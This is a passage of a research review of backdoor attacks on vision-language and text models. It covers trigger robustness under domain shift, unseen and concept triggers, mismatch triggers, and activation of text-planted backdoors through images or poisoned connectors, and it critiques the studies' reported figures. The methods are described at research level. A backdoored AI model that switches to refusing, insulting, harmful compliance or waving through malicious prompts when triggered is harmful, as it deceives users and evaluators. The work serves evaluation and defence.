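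The patch is a problem for this explanation because it is also fixed and independent of the model. Liang and colleagues respond that a trigger must be conspicuous too, but they give no measure of conspicuousness that could be used to predict the result. Two other attacks fit the explanation poorly. An algorithm optimised the most successful text trigger using a particular model, and DualKey's patch, which was also optimised, survived expressionist training.

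The other explanation is that the trigger competes with the image's content for influence over the answer. A trigger picture blended into the image weakens the original content everywhere, whereas a patch leaves most of it visible. Heat maps showing which parts of the image influenced the model support this explanation. When the model was trained on restyled pictures, the patch still activated the backdoor on pictures in the same style. On ordinary photographs, the patch had some influence, but the rest of the scene had more.

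The researchers also found some numerical support by comparing how image-text similarity changed for clean and triggered inputs in four attacks under the answer shift. In the three more successful attacks, similarity fell more for clean inputs. The least successful, the Shakespearean attack, showed the opposite. But four attacks are a small sample, and a correlation between success and similarity does not show which causes the other.

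I think competition is the more useful of the two ideas, because it explains the difference between the patch and the blended picture. *BackdoorVLM* found the same ranking on LLaVA without any domain shift, so the blended picture may just be easier to learn. But that can't fully explain the OpenFlamingo results, because the patch also worked well there until the pictures changed.

### How much MABA improved on the patch

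Liang and colleagues used these ideas to design MABA, which has an image-only version and a version that adds a text trigger. In the published paper, they report that the image-only version raised the patch's ASR-G by 36.4%. In an earlier version of the paper, they give the figure as 36.4% in the abstract, 86% in the list of contributions and 114.5% in the results.

The figures of 36.4% and 114.5% both compare the same averages, 0.318 for the patch and 0.682 for MABA. MABA's average is 36.4 percentage points higher, which is a relative increase of 114.5%. The 86% figure can't be derived from the table, and the published version no longer includes it.

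The averages themselves are also slightly off. Each should summarise six scores, from three models and two styles:

patch: (0.13 + 0.15 + 0.94 + 0.18 + 0.19 + 0.01) / 6 = 0.267

MABA: (0.81 + 0.82 + 0.21 + 0.77 + 0.80 + 0.26) / 6 = 0.612

The gain is therefore about 34.5 points. It comes entirely from OpenFlamingo and Otter, where the average rose from 0.16 to 0.80. On the third model, BLIP-2, the average fell from 0.48 to 0.24. The blended picture, a much older attack, scored at least 0.98 on all three models. Liang and colleagues prefer MABA because it is harder to notice, but this is an advantage only if someone inspects the images.

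The paper's other main result is a 97% success rate at a poisoning rate of 0.2%, using a larger training set of 350,000 examples that mixed public data with deliberately shifted images and text. According to the supplement by Liang and colleagues, the image-only MABA reached 95.32% on COCO, slightly below the claimed 97%. The version with a text trigger reached 99.98%, and the blended picture reached 99.48%. Even the ordinary patch worked 81.32% of the time, which again suggests that it fails badly only when the training data contain nothing like the users' pictures.

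### The same trigger on other models

Results can be quite different for other models, even when the shift is small. *MTAttack* (2025) describes an attack that plants several triggers in one model, each with its own target. In one test, the researchers poisoned models with images from Flickr30K and tested them on COCO, which is also a collection of everyday photographs. Liang and colleagues had concluded that minor shifts like this make little difference.

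With a single target, the blended trigger worked on LLaVA 99.80% of the time on Flickr30K and 99.60% on COCO. On MiniGPT-v2, another open VLM, its success rate fell from 98.00% on Flickr30K to 45.00% on COCO, and on Qwen2.5-VL it fell from 27.00% to 3.50%. The warping trigger, which hardly worked on LLaVA, fell from 94.40% to 30.40% on Qwen. The blended trigger's robustness in OpenFlamingo therefore does not extend to every model. The paper's new attack was much more reliable, succeeding 95.60% to 100% of the time on COCO across the three models.

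In a separate experiment, Liang and colleagues found that none of their attacks, including MABA, worked more than 3.2% of the time on LLaVA. They had trained only 3 million of its parameters, compared with about 1 billion in OpenFlamingo, and they recommend limiting the number of trained parameters as a defence. This may help, but the limit would probably have to be very strict, since LoRA was enough to plant a working backdoor in LLaVA in the *BackdoorVLM* tests.

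### An attacker with only unfamiliar data

The attackers considered so far supply data that someone else uses for training. In *Backdooring Vision-Language Models with Out-of-Distribution Data*, Lyu, Yao and colleagues (2025) studied an attacker who trains the model but has no examples from its original training dataset. Their method, VLOOD, is designed to plant a backdoor under this restriction without damaging the model's ordinary behaviour.

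The researchers tested captioning and visual question answering. For captioning, they planted the backdoor using 3,000 image-text pairs from COCO and tested it on Flickr8k and Flickr30K, or planted it using Flickr8k and tested it on COCO. For question answering, they planted it using either OK-VQA or VQAv2 and tested it on the other. Most tests used BLIP-2, and the researchers trained only its connector.

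The target behaviour was to insert a fixed piece of text into an otherwise accurate answer. The attack success rate (ASR) measured how often the text appeared. To measure the quality of a triggered caption, the researchers removed the inserted text and compared the rest with human-written captions.

In captioning, VLOOD worked on 99.7% to 99.9% of triggered images. In question answering, it worked on 97.7% of them in OK-VQA and 98.3% in VQAv2. The inserted text never appeared in captions of clean images, but it appeared in 2.1% of answers about clean images in OK-VQA and 0.7% in VQAv2.

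An ordinary patch attack did just as well on ASR, reaching at least 99.2% on all three caption datasets, but the shift made captions for clean images worse. Without any trigger, the patch-trained model inserted the target text into 32.8% of its COCO captions, and a similar model trained with the patch in random positions did so in 69.4%. On Flickr8k, the patch attack also cut the CIDEr score for clean images from 113.5 to 50.0, while VLOOD's model scored 115.0. An evaluator would soon notice the damage from the older attacks but would find nothing wrong in VLOOD's captions.

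The damage is easier to see in question answering, where VLOOD lowered clean-input scores from 45.0 to 39.4 on OK-VQA and from 66.1 to 60.9 on VQAv2. As with *BackdoorVLM*, some of that loss may come from the extra training itself.

These results are consistent with the patch's collapse in OpenFlamingo, because Lyu and colleagues moved between collections of ordinary photographs, a much smaller change than redrawing every picture. Their attacker also controlled the training, and half of the examples carried the trigger. The results show how little substitute data such an attacker needs.

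### Whether same-domain tests overstate the danger

In the restyling experiment, the six image triggers had an average ASR of 48% on COCO after expressionist training and 27% after realist training, much lower than results without a shift would suggest. For a given trigger, the usual tests therefore exaggerate the threat, and a published ASR near 100% is a poor predictor of how well the trigger will work on other kinds of images.

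It is less persuasive as an argument about security, because an attacker chooses which trigger to use. The best of the six kept an ASR above 98% on COCO in both styles, and changing the questions had little effect on most of the text triggers. Newer attacks may also be more robust than the ones in this experiment. *ReShift* (2026) describes a backdoor in a VLM's step-by-step reasoning and reports higher success than earlier attacks on two benchmarks unlike its training data, MMMU (university-level questions) and MathVista (mathematical problems with figures).

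The attacker can't be sure of success either. The blended picture's success rate dropped from 98.00% to 45.00% on MiniGPT-v2, which is enough to spoil many plans, and an attacker could not have predicted this from the results on LLaVA. But an attack that works 45% of the time is still serious if the attacker can try again with another picture.

Testing on the wrong images can also make a backdoored model look safe. An evaluator who knew the patch and tried it on COCO photographs would have recorded an ASR of 7.68% for the expressionist-trained model. The evaluator might then have concluded that the attack had failed, although the patch still activated the backdoor on expressionist pictures.

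## When the trigger or the target never appeared in training

In a trigger shift, the trigger changes between training and use, unlike in the restyling experiment, where the pictures changed but the trigger stayed the same. Even after someone discovers a trigger and blocks it, other inputs may still activate the same backdoor.

### The trigger generalisation gap

Feng, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Lilith*, poisoned image classifiers with a single trigger and tested them with a family of triggers that never appeared in training. They measured the difference as the trigger generalisation gap:

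gap = max(ASR with the training trigger − average ASR with the unseen family, 0)

In one experiment, they trained a classifier on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, and poisoned 1% of the data. The training trigger worked 99.5% of the time and the main unseen family 97.1%, so the gap was 99.5 − 97.1 = 2.4 percentage points. Other families did worse:

| Triggers in the test | ASR (%) | Gap (points) |
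|---|---|---|
| Training trigger | 99.5 | – |
| Main unseen family | 97.1 | 2.4 |
| Random variants within a set range of the training trigger | 75.0 | 24.5 |
| Triggers outside that range | 10.1 | 89.4 |

The triggers in the main family were selected to work, so 97.1% is what a capable attacker can achieve. The 75.0% for random variants is a better guide to accidental changes, though results varied across variants, with a standard deviation of 9.9 points.

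The 10.1% ASR may not reflect any activation. ASR excludes pictures that belong to the target class, so a model that ignored the trigger should score close to zero. But one in ten CIFAR-10 pictures belongs to the target class, and including those by mistake would give about 10%. Or these triggers may have spoiled the pictures so badly that the model was guessing.

The gap means little without the two success rates used to calculate it. A backdoor that works only 5% of the time with its own trigger can't have a gap above 5 points, however badly it generalises. Because the gap can't fall below zero, it also doesn't show when unseen triggers work better than the original.

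Feng and colleagues repeated the main test on five datasets, five classifier designs and three poisoning rates. The unseen family's ASR was at least 90.0% in all 75 combinations, and the largest gap was 5.4 points. However, all of the models were image classifiers with a fixed list of classes, so applying the results to models that also take text is an inference.

### Why an unseen trigger can work

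A classifier turns a picture into an internal vector before it chooses a class. According to Feng and colleagues, poisoning creates a region of these vectors that the classifier assigns to the target class. Pictures with the training trigger have vectors in this region, and so does any other input that the classifier represents similarly, even if it looks quite different.

Whether a new trigger works then depends on two distances. The first is how far the centre of the region lies from the point where the model would choose another class. The second is how far the new trigger's vectors stray from that centre. Let γ be the target's lead over the next-best class at the centre, and let L be the most that any class's score can change per unit of distance. A new trigger whose vectors stay within a distance ρ of the centre will work if

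2Lρ < γ

The 2 is there because the target's score may fall while a rival's rises. If the target leads by 10 and no score changes by more than 1 per unit of distance, every vector less than 5 units from the centre still produces the target.

A trigger is guaranteed to work when the inequality holds, but it can also work when the inequality doesn't hold. Feng and colleagues did not estimate L for their models, so their results don't test the inequality directly. There is better evidence for the general idea that a trigger is more likely to work if a model represents it much like the training trigger. Random variants that a separate model represented this way worked 93.5% of the time, compared with 75.0% for random variants in general. Similarity to the training trigger in one model therefore helped to predict whether a variant would work in another.

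VLMs also process inputs as vectors, so the same account could apply to them. *Under the Skin* (2026) offers some support, reporting that activation in multimodal models depends mainly on the meaning of the internal vectors, not their position in the input. But a VLM generates an answer word by word, so there is no single class boundary to measure distance from.

### Unseen triggers in vision-language models

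In *Once Poisoned, Arbitrarily Controlled*, Lin, Jin and colleagues (2026) tested VLMs with both triggers and targets that were absent from the poisoned data. Each trigger corresponded to a caption, which the backdoored model was meant to give instead of describing the main picture. On LLaVA-1.6, the attack worked 97.29% of the time with trigger-caption pairs from training and 92.00% with new pairs.

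Two earlier attacks dropped to 0% on new pairs, *MTAttack*'s multi-trigger attack from 100% and the similar TrojVLM from 97.57%. This isn't surprising, since nothing in their training linked the new trigger to the new caption. But Lin and colleagues poisoned their model with many varied pairs, from which it could learn a general rule. The classifiers in *Lilith* generalised from a single trigger, and Lin and colleagues' result is not evidence that a VLM would do the same.

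The 92.00% also has to be compared with a clean model's rate. The trigger in that test was a small, visible picture of whatever the caption described, and a clean model produced a matching caption 43.33% of the time just by describing that picture. A less visible kind of trigger gives a fairer comparison. It worked on 86.00% of new pairs in the backdoored model, while the clean model's rate for triggers of that kind was 1.67%.

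### What a language model takes the trigger to be

Experiments on text-only models show that it is hard to predict which variants of a trigger will work. Microsoft found that fragments of a trigger phrase often activated a backdoor, but in *A Study of Backdoors in Instruction Fine-tuned Language Models* (2024), the attack's success rate fell from 99.23% with a three-word trigger to 20.94% with only one of its words. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) reports that even entirely different words could produce the harmful response.

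Lelle (2026), in *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors*, tested the limits more systematically with 42 phrases in ten categories. The models were meant to recognise malicious prompts, and the backdoor made them accept any prompt that began with a citation of one RFC (a type of internet standards document). Citations of other RFCs also triggered the backdoor in a small Qwen model, with an average success rate of 96%. The average was 17% for citations that had the same structure but named other kinds of standards.

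A small Llama model learned a different pattern from the same trigger. It responded 90% of the time to phrases beginning with "per", the first word of the citation, and 5% of the time to other phrases. An evaluator who knew the exact trigger and had tested its variants on Qwen would still have wrongly predicted which variants worked on Llama.

### A concept as the trigger

A trigger can also be a concept, such as the presence of a dog. Every dog looks different, so the trigger in new test photographs will differ somewhat from the one in training.

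Shen, Lyu and colleagues (2025), in *Concept-Guided Backdoor Attack on Vision Language Models*, trained models to insert a fixed phrase into captions of pictures that clearly showed a chosen concept. In question answering, the target was the word "banana". They poisoned 1% of the data and left the pictures unaltered. With dogs as the trigger, the results were:

| Task and dataset | BLIP-2 ASR (%) | LLaVA-1.5-7B ASR (%) |
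|---|---|---|
| Captions, Flickr8k | 83.0 | 100.0 |
| Captions, Flickr30k | 100.0 | 95.8 |
| Captions, COCO | 96.2 | 100.0 |
| Questions, OK-VQA | 82.4 | 98.1 |

Some of these percentages are probably based on few pictures. Shen and colleagues describe, for example, a test set of 1,000 photographs in which 30 show the concept strongly enough to count. Even 30 successes out of 30 would show only, with 95% confidence, that the true rate is above about 90%.

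Most other concrete concepts also worked on BLIP-2, with success rates on Flickr8k ranging from 70% for grass to 100% for snow and water. Success was less predictable for more abstract concepts, with rates of 100% for "yellow" but 35.7% for "curved". Under domain shift, the dog trigger planted in BLIP-2 with Flickr8k worked on 100% of the relevant Flickr30k pictures but only 62.5% of those in COCO.

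Shen and colleagues then passed the pictures through an autoencoder, which compresses and reconstructs each one. This tends to keep common features and lose unusual details. The success rate of patches and other pixel triggers fell sharply, while the concept trigger kept working. A photograph of a dog has normal pixels, so a filter for odd pixels would not remove it. The filter could stop the backdoor only by removing the dog, which would make the model useless for describing dogs.

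But concept triggers have a weakness that patches lack, which is that they occur in ordinary inputs. Suppose that one photograph in 100 shows the concept strongly enough, and that the backdoor always works. The probability that 300 random photographs include at least one that activates it is

1 − 0.99^300 ≈ 0.95

Anyone who read the 300 captions would probably notice the strange phrase. An attacker could choose a rarer concept to avoid this, but might then struggle to find enough training examples.

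The attack also requires more control over training than the poisoning rate suggests. Shen and colleagues assumed that the attacker runs the training, and they gave the poisoned examples extra weight. Without that weight, the attack on LLaVA never worked on Flickr8k, so someone who could only contribute 1% of the data would apparently have failed.

It also damaged ordinary captions, lowering LLaVA's CIDEr score on COCO from 137.8 to 118.0, whereas a model poisoned with a patch scored 134.8. A change in style is unlikely to explain the drop, because the researchers had already fine-tuned the clean model on COCO captions.

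### Errors on a label absent from the poisoned data

In their second attack, Shen and colleagues made models misname cats even though no caption in the backdoor training mentioned cats. A model recognises a cat partly through features that other things share, such as soft fur or pointed ears, so changing how it uses those features can affect how it recognises cats even if none appear in the data.

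The researchers tested the models on COCO photographs that a clean model had captioned with the word "cat". They counted the attack as successful when the backdoored model's caption omitted the word. On LLaVA, the success rate was 34.1% after training on Flickr8k, 70.5% after Flickr30k and 98.9% after COCO, the largest of the three. Clean models trained on the same datasets omitted the word at most 4.0% of the time.

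A missing word is a generous definition of success, because a caption that says "kitten" counts too. Shen and colleagues had another language model sort the successes into substitutions, synonyms and omissions. After COCO training, 126 of the 174 successes named something else, 26 used a synonym and 22 left the animal out. The percentages imply about 176 test photographs, so the rate of real substitutions was

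126 / 176 ≈ 72%

or about 27 points below the headline figure. The corresponding rates are 61% for Flickr30k and 31% for Flickr8k.

The label was "unseen" only in the stage that planted the backdoor, which excluded cats. The models had already learned about cats in their original training. Shen and colleagues also used an earlier training stage to learn which features go with which words, and did not filter cats out of it.

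Shen and colleagues also compared rates in the clean and backdoored models for eight more labels that were absent from the backdoor training. The rate rose from 20% to 80% for "mouse" and from 52% to 97% for "teddy", but hardly changed for "bus" or "balcony". They suggest that mice and teddies are more closely associated with cats, which is plausible, though eight labels are too few to establish it. Whatever the reason, these side effects give an evaluator more chances to notice the problem.

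### When the image and the question disagree

*Backdoor Attack on Vision Language Models with Stealthy Semantic Manipulation* (Zhong, Sun and colleagues, 2025) describes an attack called BadSem, whose trigger is a mismatch between the image and the question. For example, a user asks about a red curtain when the curtain in the picture is white. If the user asks about a red bus and the bus in the picture is red, the model should answer normally.

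The researchers tested four VLMs on VQAv2 and GQA, a similar collection of questions. Some models learned to respond to mismatched colours and others to mismatched objects, such as a question about a dog when the picture shows a cat. The researchers created each mismatch by changing either the question or the picture.

On Llama 3.2 Vision, the backdoor worked 95% to 100% of the time on the kind of mismatch used in training. A colour backdoor tested with mismatched objects, or an object backdoor tested with mismatched colours, worked only about 1% to 15% of the time. Across all four models, the ranges were 91% to 100% for the kind of mismatch used in training and 0.8% to 21% for the other kind. Two row labels in the transfer results appear to be swapped, but this doesn't affect the ranges.

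These figures use a lenient measure. Zhong and colleagues tried several mismatches for many image-question pairs, and counted a pair as a success if at least one of them worked. With five independent attempts that each work half the time, this measure would give

1 − 0.5^5 ≈ 97%

The high rates may therefore overstate how often a single attempt succeeds. The low rates are even more convincing, because the backdoor usually failed despite several attempts.

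A person would describe both kinds of trigger as a question that doesn't fit the picture. The models evidently learned something narrower, probably closer to "the colour in the question is wrong". An evaluator told only that the trigger was a mismatch could easily test the wrong kind of mismatch and conclude the model was clean.

Zhong and colleagues also moved the same kind of mismatch from the question to the picture, or the other way round. The table gives the ASR in per cent for Llama 3.2 Vision, with VQAv2 before the slash and GQA after it.

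| Mismatch in training | Same input type | Other input type |
|---|---|---|
| Colour, through the question | 100.00 / 99.93 | 89.59 / 46.79 |
| Colour, through the picture | 98.60 / 94.99 | 93.17 / 40.24 |
| Object, through the question | 99.61 / 99.74 | 76.90 / 85.82 |
| Object, through the picture | 96.83 / 94.97 | 98.94 / 93.41 |

Backdoors trained on altered objects in pictures carried over almost completely, but colour backdoors lost more than half their success on GQA. Results also varied by model. A colour backdoor planted through pictures still worked 96.39% of the time on GQA in the smaller of two Qwen2-VL models, compared with 40.24% in Llama.

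Zhong and colleagues suggest that Qwen2-VL combines images and text more effectively, but they leave the causes to future work. Part of the explanation may be that a model trained on recoloured photographs partly learns to recognise the recolouring, which is absent when only the question changes. The object backdoors planted through pictures can't have depended much on traces of editing, because they also worked on unedited photographs. Testing the colour backdoors on recoloured pictures that still match the question would help show whether they depend on such traces.

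### What a held-out-trigger test needs

In these experiments, a backdoor seems to have worked on new inputs when the model represented them much like the poisoned ones. Human judgments of similarity predicted this poorly. Photographs of different dogs worked as the same trigger, but two kinds of mismatch that sound similar when described did not. The explanation is still a hypothesis for the VLMs, and it risks becoming circular if the only evidence that the model represents two inputs similarly is that both activate the backdoor. A proper test would measure the similarity first and use it to predict which triggers will work.

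A held-out-trigger test should include close variants of the training trigger, other members of the same category and triggers from different categories, with a separate result for each. A single average can be misleading. If half of the unseen triggers in *Lilith* had come from the main family and half from outside the permitted range, the average ASR would have been

(97.1 + 10.1) / 2 = 53.6%

which describes neither group. The categories also need to cover several guesses about what the model has learned, since Lelle's two models learned different triggers from the same phrase.

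The evaluator should run the same triggers on a comparable clean model. Lin and colleagues' visible pictures succeeded 43.33% of the time on such a model. The evaluator should also test the backdoored model on matched inputs without a trigger. For BadSem, these are questions that fit the picture, and one LLaVA model gave the attacker's answer to 6.80% of such questions about colour.

A test of unseen triggers should also include the original trigger. If the original no longer works, perhaps because the test pictures are too different from the poisoned ones, researchers can't tell from the failure of the unseen triggers how far the backdoor generalises.

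## When a backdoor planted through text is activated through images

BadSem's trigger involves both the picture and the question from the start. *Under the Skin* (October 2026) tests a larger change between planting and activation. It plants backdoors using text alone, then tries to activate them through the image while the user's words contain no trigger. If this works, a filter that removes the trigger word does not stop the backdoor.

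The researchers call this "backdoor infection", which is a slightly misleading name because nothing in the model changes. Only the input does.

### Why a picture can stand in for a word

In a typical open VLM, the picture and the words reach the language model as a single list of vectors. With v for the picture's vectors and w for the words', its input is

h = (v₁, …, vₘ, w₁, …, wₙ)

Poisoned text can teach the language model to respond to a trigger word only by teaching it to respond to that word's vector, t. The central hypothesis of *Under the Skin* is that the model shows the target behaviour whenever t appears in h, including among the picture's vectors. A picture would then have the same effect as the written word if the encoder and connector turned it into a list of vectors containing t.

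Lyu's test of a backdoor with an image trigger offers some support for this. When Lyu set all the image tokens to zero except the 1% that contained the trigger, the attack still worked at a high rate. A few vectors can evidently be enough to activate a backdoor, whatever the rest of the image shows.

The hypothesis also requires that a vector's position matter little. The researchers note that their trigger words work anywhere in a prompt. But they had inserted three of their four triggers at random positions during training, which encouraged the models to ignore position. The fourth, a phrase that always came first, carried over less well. In the refusal tests with a black image, it raised the target behaviour by 24 percentage points on average, compared with 55 for a single word. The phrase is also longer than one token, so position may not be the only reason.

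A suitable picture must also exist. *Under the Skin* proves that one exists if the encoder and connector are invertible, meaning that any vectors can be traced back to a picture that produces them. Real encoders generally aren't invertible, so there may be no picture that produces the required vector. The proof therefore doesn't show how often the attack works in practice.

### What the attacker has to know

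The attacker needs the model's architecture and weights, the original trigger and the target behaviour, but doesn't need to alter the model. The attacker could be the person who planted the backdoor, or anyone else who has learned the trigger of a model with public weights.

Someone who knows the trigger could usually just type it. Activating the backdoor through an image is useful when a filter blocks the trigger word or when the attacker can't control the text, for example when a user asks an assistant about a picture from the attacker's website.

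### How the study measured activation

The researchers used 13 open models from the LLaVA, InternVL, Qwen-VL and Gemma families. They combined four triggers with four target behaviours: refusing, insulting the user, complying with harmful requests and labelling every film review as negative. These 16 combinations, applied to each of the 13 models, gave 208 backdoored models.

In most of the experiments, the researchers replaced some of the picture's vectors, usually 10%, with the trigger's vectors inside the model instead of altering the picture itself. This tests the hypothesis directly, but a user who can only upload a picture can't do it.

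They summarised the results with the Relative Improvement (ReI) score. Let A₀ be the attack success rate (ASR) with no trigger, A_text the ASR with the trigger in the text, and A_image the ASR with the trigger on the image side. Then

ReI = (A_image − A₀) / (A_text − A₀) if A_image is at least A₀

ReI = (A_image − A₀) / A₀ otherwise

A score of 1 means the image side works as well as the original trigger, 0 means it has no effect, and −1 means it removes the target behaviour completely. The table shows results for a one-word trigger and the refusal target, with a plain black image. The first three columns of figures are ASRs in per cent.

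| Model | No trigger | Word in the text | Vectors in the image | ReI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3 4B | 5.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 1.00 |
| Qwen-2.5-VL 3B | 2.0 | 100.0 | 97.5 | 0.97 |
| InternVL-3 14B | 16.0 | 100.0 | 93.5 | 0.92 |
| LLaVA-1.6 Mistral 7B | 6.5 | 100.0 | 51.5 | 0.48 |
| Qwen-2.5-VL 7B | 2.5 | 99.5 | 23.5 | 0.22 |
| LLaVA-1.6 Vicuna 7B | 3.5 | 99.5 | 4.0 | 0.01 |

The target behaviour became more frequent in about 170 of the 208 models, though often by only a few percentage points. How well the trigger works in text doesn't predict how well it works through images. In the table, the trigger word works at least 99.5% of the time on every model, while the same word's vectors work between 4% and 100% of the time.

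The explanation does correctly predict that the trigger's vectors won't work on the image side of Llama 3.2 Vision, where the language model accesses the picture's vectors through separate layers instead of in the word sequence. The one-word trigger caused refusals 98.0% of the time with a black image, but its vectors on the image side had no effect (9.5% refusals, compared with 10.0% without them). This is only one model, and its design doesn't stop every backdoor from crossing between inputs. BadSem's backdoor did so on the same model after training on pictures and questions together.

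### Where the 330% comes from

*Under the Skin* reports that the image route raised the ASR on Gemma-3 4B by up to 330%. The figure matches a test of the insult target on COCO photographs with the prompt "Describe the image." The trigger word in the text produced the insult 18.5% of the time, and ten copies of its vector among the picture's produced it 80.0% of the time:

(80.0 − 18.5) / 18.5 = 3.32, or 332%

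The 330% figure is so large mainly because the text trigger did badly in this test. The same word had worked 96.5% of the time with no picture and 91.0% with a black one. The result is also erratic, since one copy of the vector worked 71.0% of the time and five copies only 27.0%. The researchers inserted these vectors inside the model, so the figure doesn't show what an uploaded picture could do.

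### The test on photographs and the excluded models

For the more realistic test, the researchers paired 100 COCO photographs with the same generic prompt. The detailed results cover the 104 of the 208 models that had refusal or insult targets. Replacing 10% of the picture's vectors raised the ASR in 67 of these models, left it unchanged in 32 and lowered it in three. The other two have no usable figure.

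The scores that the paper describes as consistently positive exclude 26 of the 208 models, because their text backdoors had not carried over properly to realistic inputs. Some of these models gave empty or non-English answers. Others showed the target behaviour every time, even without the trigger. For example, InternVL-3 14B with the one-word refusal backdoor, when the trigger was absent, refused 2.0% of text-only prompts, 16.0% of prompts with a black image and 100% of requests to describe a photograph.

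Leaving out such a model is reasonable if the question is whether an image can replace a trigger word, because its ASR has no room to rise. But the conclusion then applies only to text backdoors that remain specific to their trigger when the model sees photographs. If a share s of the remaining 182 models responds to the image side, and none of the excluded ones counts as a success, the share of all the models is

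s × 182 / 208 = 0.875s

so the exclusions can't account for most of the effect. They do hide a practical problem for the attacker. A model that refuses to describe any photograph would not fool anyone for long, although text-only tests would have suggested that its backdoor was well hidden.

### Results with altered pictures

*Under the Skin* tested real altered pictures on only eight backdoored models, using 100 COCO photographs and a fixed limit on attempts for each. One search used the known trigger, and a generic search aimed only at the target behaviour. The table shows the percentage of photographs on which each search succeeded, alongside the ASR from inserting vectors directly.

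| Model and target | Inserted vectors | Search using the trigger | Generic search |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.6 Vicuna 13B, refusal | 83.0 | 100 | 100 |
| InternVL-3 2B, refusal | 89.5 | 83 | 24 |
| InternVL-3 1B, insult | 68.5 | 48 | 71 |
| Gemma-3 4B, refusal | 100.0 | 4 | Timed out |
| InternVL-3 8B, refusal | 65.0 | 4 | Timed out |
| Gemma-3 4B, insult | 100.0 | Timed out | Timed out |
| LLaVA-1.6 Mistral 7B, insult | 100.0 | Timed out | Timed out |
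| LLaVA-1.6 Vicuna 7B, insult | 79.0 | Timed out | Timed out |

The researchers count the search using the trigger as successful on five of the eight models, but on two of those it worked for only 4% of photographs. If timeouts count as zero, the average is about 30%, which is much weaker than the main results.

On Gemma-3 4B, the trigger's vectors caused a refusal every time, but the search found a working picture for only four photographs in 100. The backdoor responded to vectors on the image side, and the difficulty was finding a picture that had the same effect. A better search might succeed, so the timeouts are not evidence that these models are safe.

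Using the trigger reduced the computation for each search attempt on LLaVA-1.6 Vicuna 13B to about a twentieth of what the generic search needed. In one example, the search using the trigger made nearly invisible changes to the picture, though the researchers say they chose that example because it was unusually clear. In most other cases, the two searches altered the pictures to a similar degree.

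### Backdoor or ordinary adversarial weakness?

The most serious objection to these results is that altered pictures can also mislead models that have no backdoor. *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models* (2025) reviews several demonstrations, including *Image Hijacks* by Bailey and colleagues (2023), in which altered pictures made VLMs produce text that the attacker had chosen. *Breaking the weakest link to evade vision language models* (2026) studies attackers who have full access only to the image encoder and do not need to poison the model's training.

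To separate the two explanations, researchers would need a comparable clean model, fine-tuned on the same prompts with their normal answers and no trigger. They would run the same search on it, with the same photographs, limits and target. The backdoor's own contribution would be

ASR on the backdoored model − ASR on the clean model

*Under the Skin* compares altered pictures with unaltered ones on the same backdoored model, but not on a model without the backdoor. The generic search also ran on backdoored models, so its successes could come from the backdoor or from ordinary weakness in the model. On InternVL-3 1B, it beat the search that used the trigger by 71% to 48%, which at least shows that knowing the trigger was not essential there.

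The objection is weaker for the inserted vectors. Nobody tuned them to produce an insult, and a clean model has no reason to respond with one to the odd word they represent. However, replacing a tenth of a picture's vectors also disrupts the picture, which might be enough to set off a model that already refuses too readily. Inserting the vectors of an unrelated word would have ruled this out. Even so, the pattern across models, with no effect in Llama 3.2 Vision, is fairly convincing evidence that a text backdoor can respond to input from the image side. How much the backdoor contributed to the success of the altered pictures is still unknown.

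### The connector study and its control

In May 2026, Wang, Bai and colleagues did test a clean system in *Cross-Modal Backdoor Attack on Connector-based Multimodal Large Language Models*. In their scenario, an attacker publishes a poisoned connector, which a developer then combines with a genuine encoder and language model. The researchers planted each backdoor, designed to make the system output a fixed sentence, through one type of input and tried to activate it through the others. Systems with poisoned connectors never produced the sentence on ordinary inputs, and their captions scored about as well as before.

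The table gives the attack success rate (ASR) in per cent, for PandaGPT before the slash and for NExT-GPT after it. Both are open models that accept images, audio and text.

| Planted through | Activated through images | Through audio | Through text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Images | 99.5 / 99.7 | 99.2 / 99.4 | 99.4 / 99.8 |
| Audio | 74.5 / 96.0 | 99.8 / 99.6 | 98.5 / 99.9 |
| Text | 92.5 / 99.0 | 95.0 / 99.8 | 99.7 / 99.9 |

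Nine of the 12 cross-modal results are above 95%, but only the image column comes from inputs that somebody could submit. For audio, the researchers altered features computed from the recordings. For text, they altered vectors directly, and there may be no sentence that produces those vectors, so Wang and colleagues call the text test a diagnostic. The table's four cross-modal results with real inputs are 74.5%, 92.5%, 96.0% and 99.0%. On a third model, ChatBridge, a backdoor planted through audio worked through images 89.0% of the time.

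These rates also depend on how much the image can be altered. They were measured at the highest limit tested, which let each pixel value change by up to about 13% of its range. With a quarter of that limit, images activated PandaGPT's audio backdoor only 1.5% of the time and its text backdoor 14.5% of the time. For NExT-GPT, the rates were 10.0% and 33.0%.

The results for PandaGPT's audio backdoor and pictures fit the idea that a backdoor occupies a region of a model's internal vectors. Before any alteration, the vectors for pictures were farther from the backdoor's region than in any other pair tested, and this pair also had the lowest attack success rate.

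As a control, the researchers altered inputs to a version of PandaGPT that had a clean connector, aiming directly at the target sentence. They compared this with the backdoor planted through images.

| Altered input | Clean connector | Poisoned connector | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Images | 81.5 | 99.5 | 18.0 |
| Audio | 98.5 | 99.2 | 0.7 |
| Text | 99.2 | 99.4 | 0.2 |

These figures, which Wang and colleagues present as a win for their attack, also seriously weaken its cross-modal claim. Through audio and text, the cross-modal routes for this backdoor, the poisoned connector added less than one point to what an attacker could do without it. The audio backdoor reached 74.5% through images, below the 81.5% that altered images reached on the clean connector.

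The attacker may still benefit from the poisoned connector. Wang and colleagues assume that the direct attack needs repeated feedback from the deployed system, whereas the poisoned connector lets the attacker prepare inputs offline. Working offline is more convenient, but it doesn't determine whether the attacker can reach the target.

Smaller changes to the inputs might also make the control more sensitive, since the two rates can hardly differ when both are close to 100%. Another useful test would apply one fixed alteration to every input, as with an ordinary trigger. On the clean connector, this never worked for images or audio, though it worked 97.0% of the time for text vectors. A fixed pattern that worked on many pictures with the poisoned connector would look much more like a backdoor, but the study doesn't report such a test.

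Simple processing stopped many of the altered pictures. JPEG compression cut the ASR to 0.0%, but the ASR rose back to between 82.5% and 93.0% when the researchers accounted for compression in preparing the pictures. *Under the Skin* says that input sanitisation is ineffective against its attack, but reports no test of this.

### When a two-input backdoor needs only one

A backdoor can also depend on fewer inputs than its designer intended. *When One Modality Rules Them All*, from March 2026, calls this modality collapse. Its researchers used photographs of faces to poison InstructPix2Pix, an image editor that takes a picture and a written instruction. Each backdoor had one trigger in the picture and another in the text, and was meant to make the editor produce a target image.

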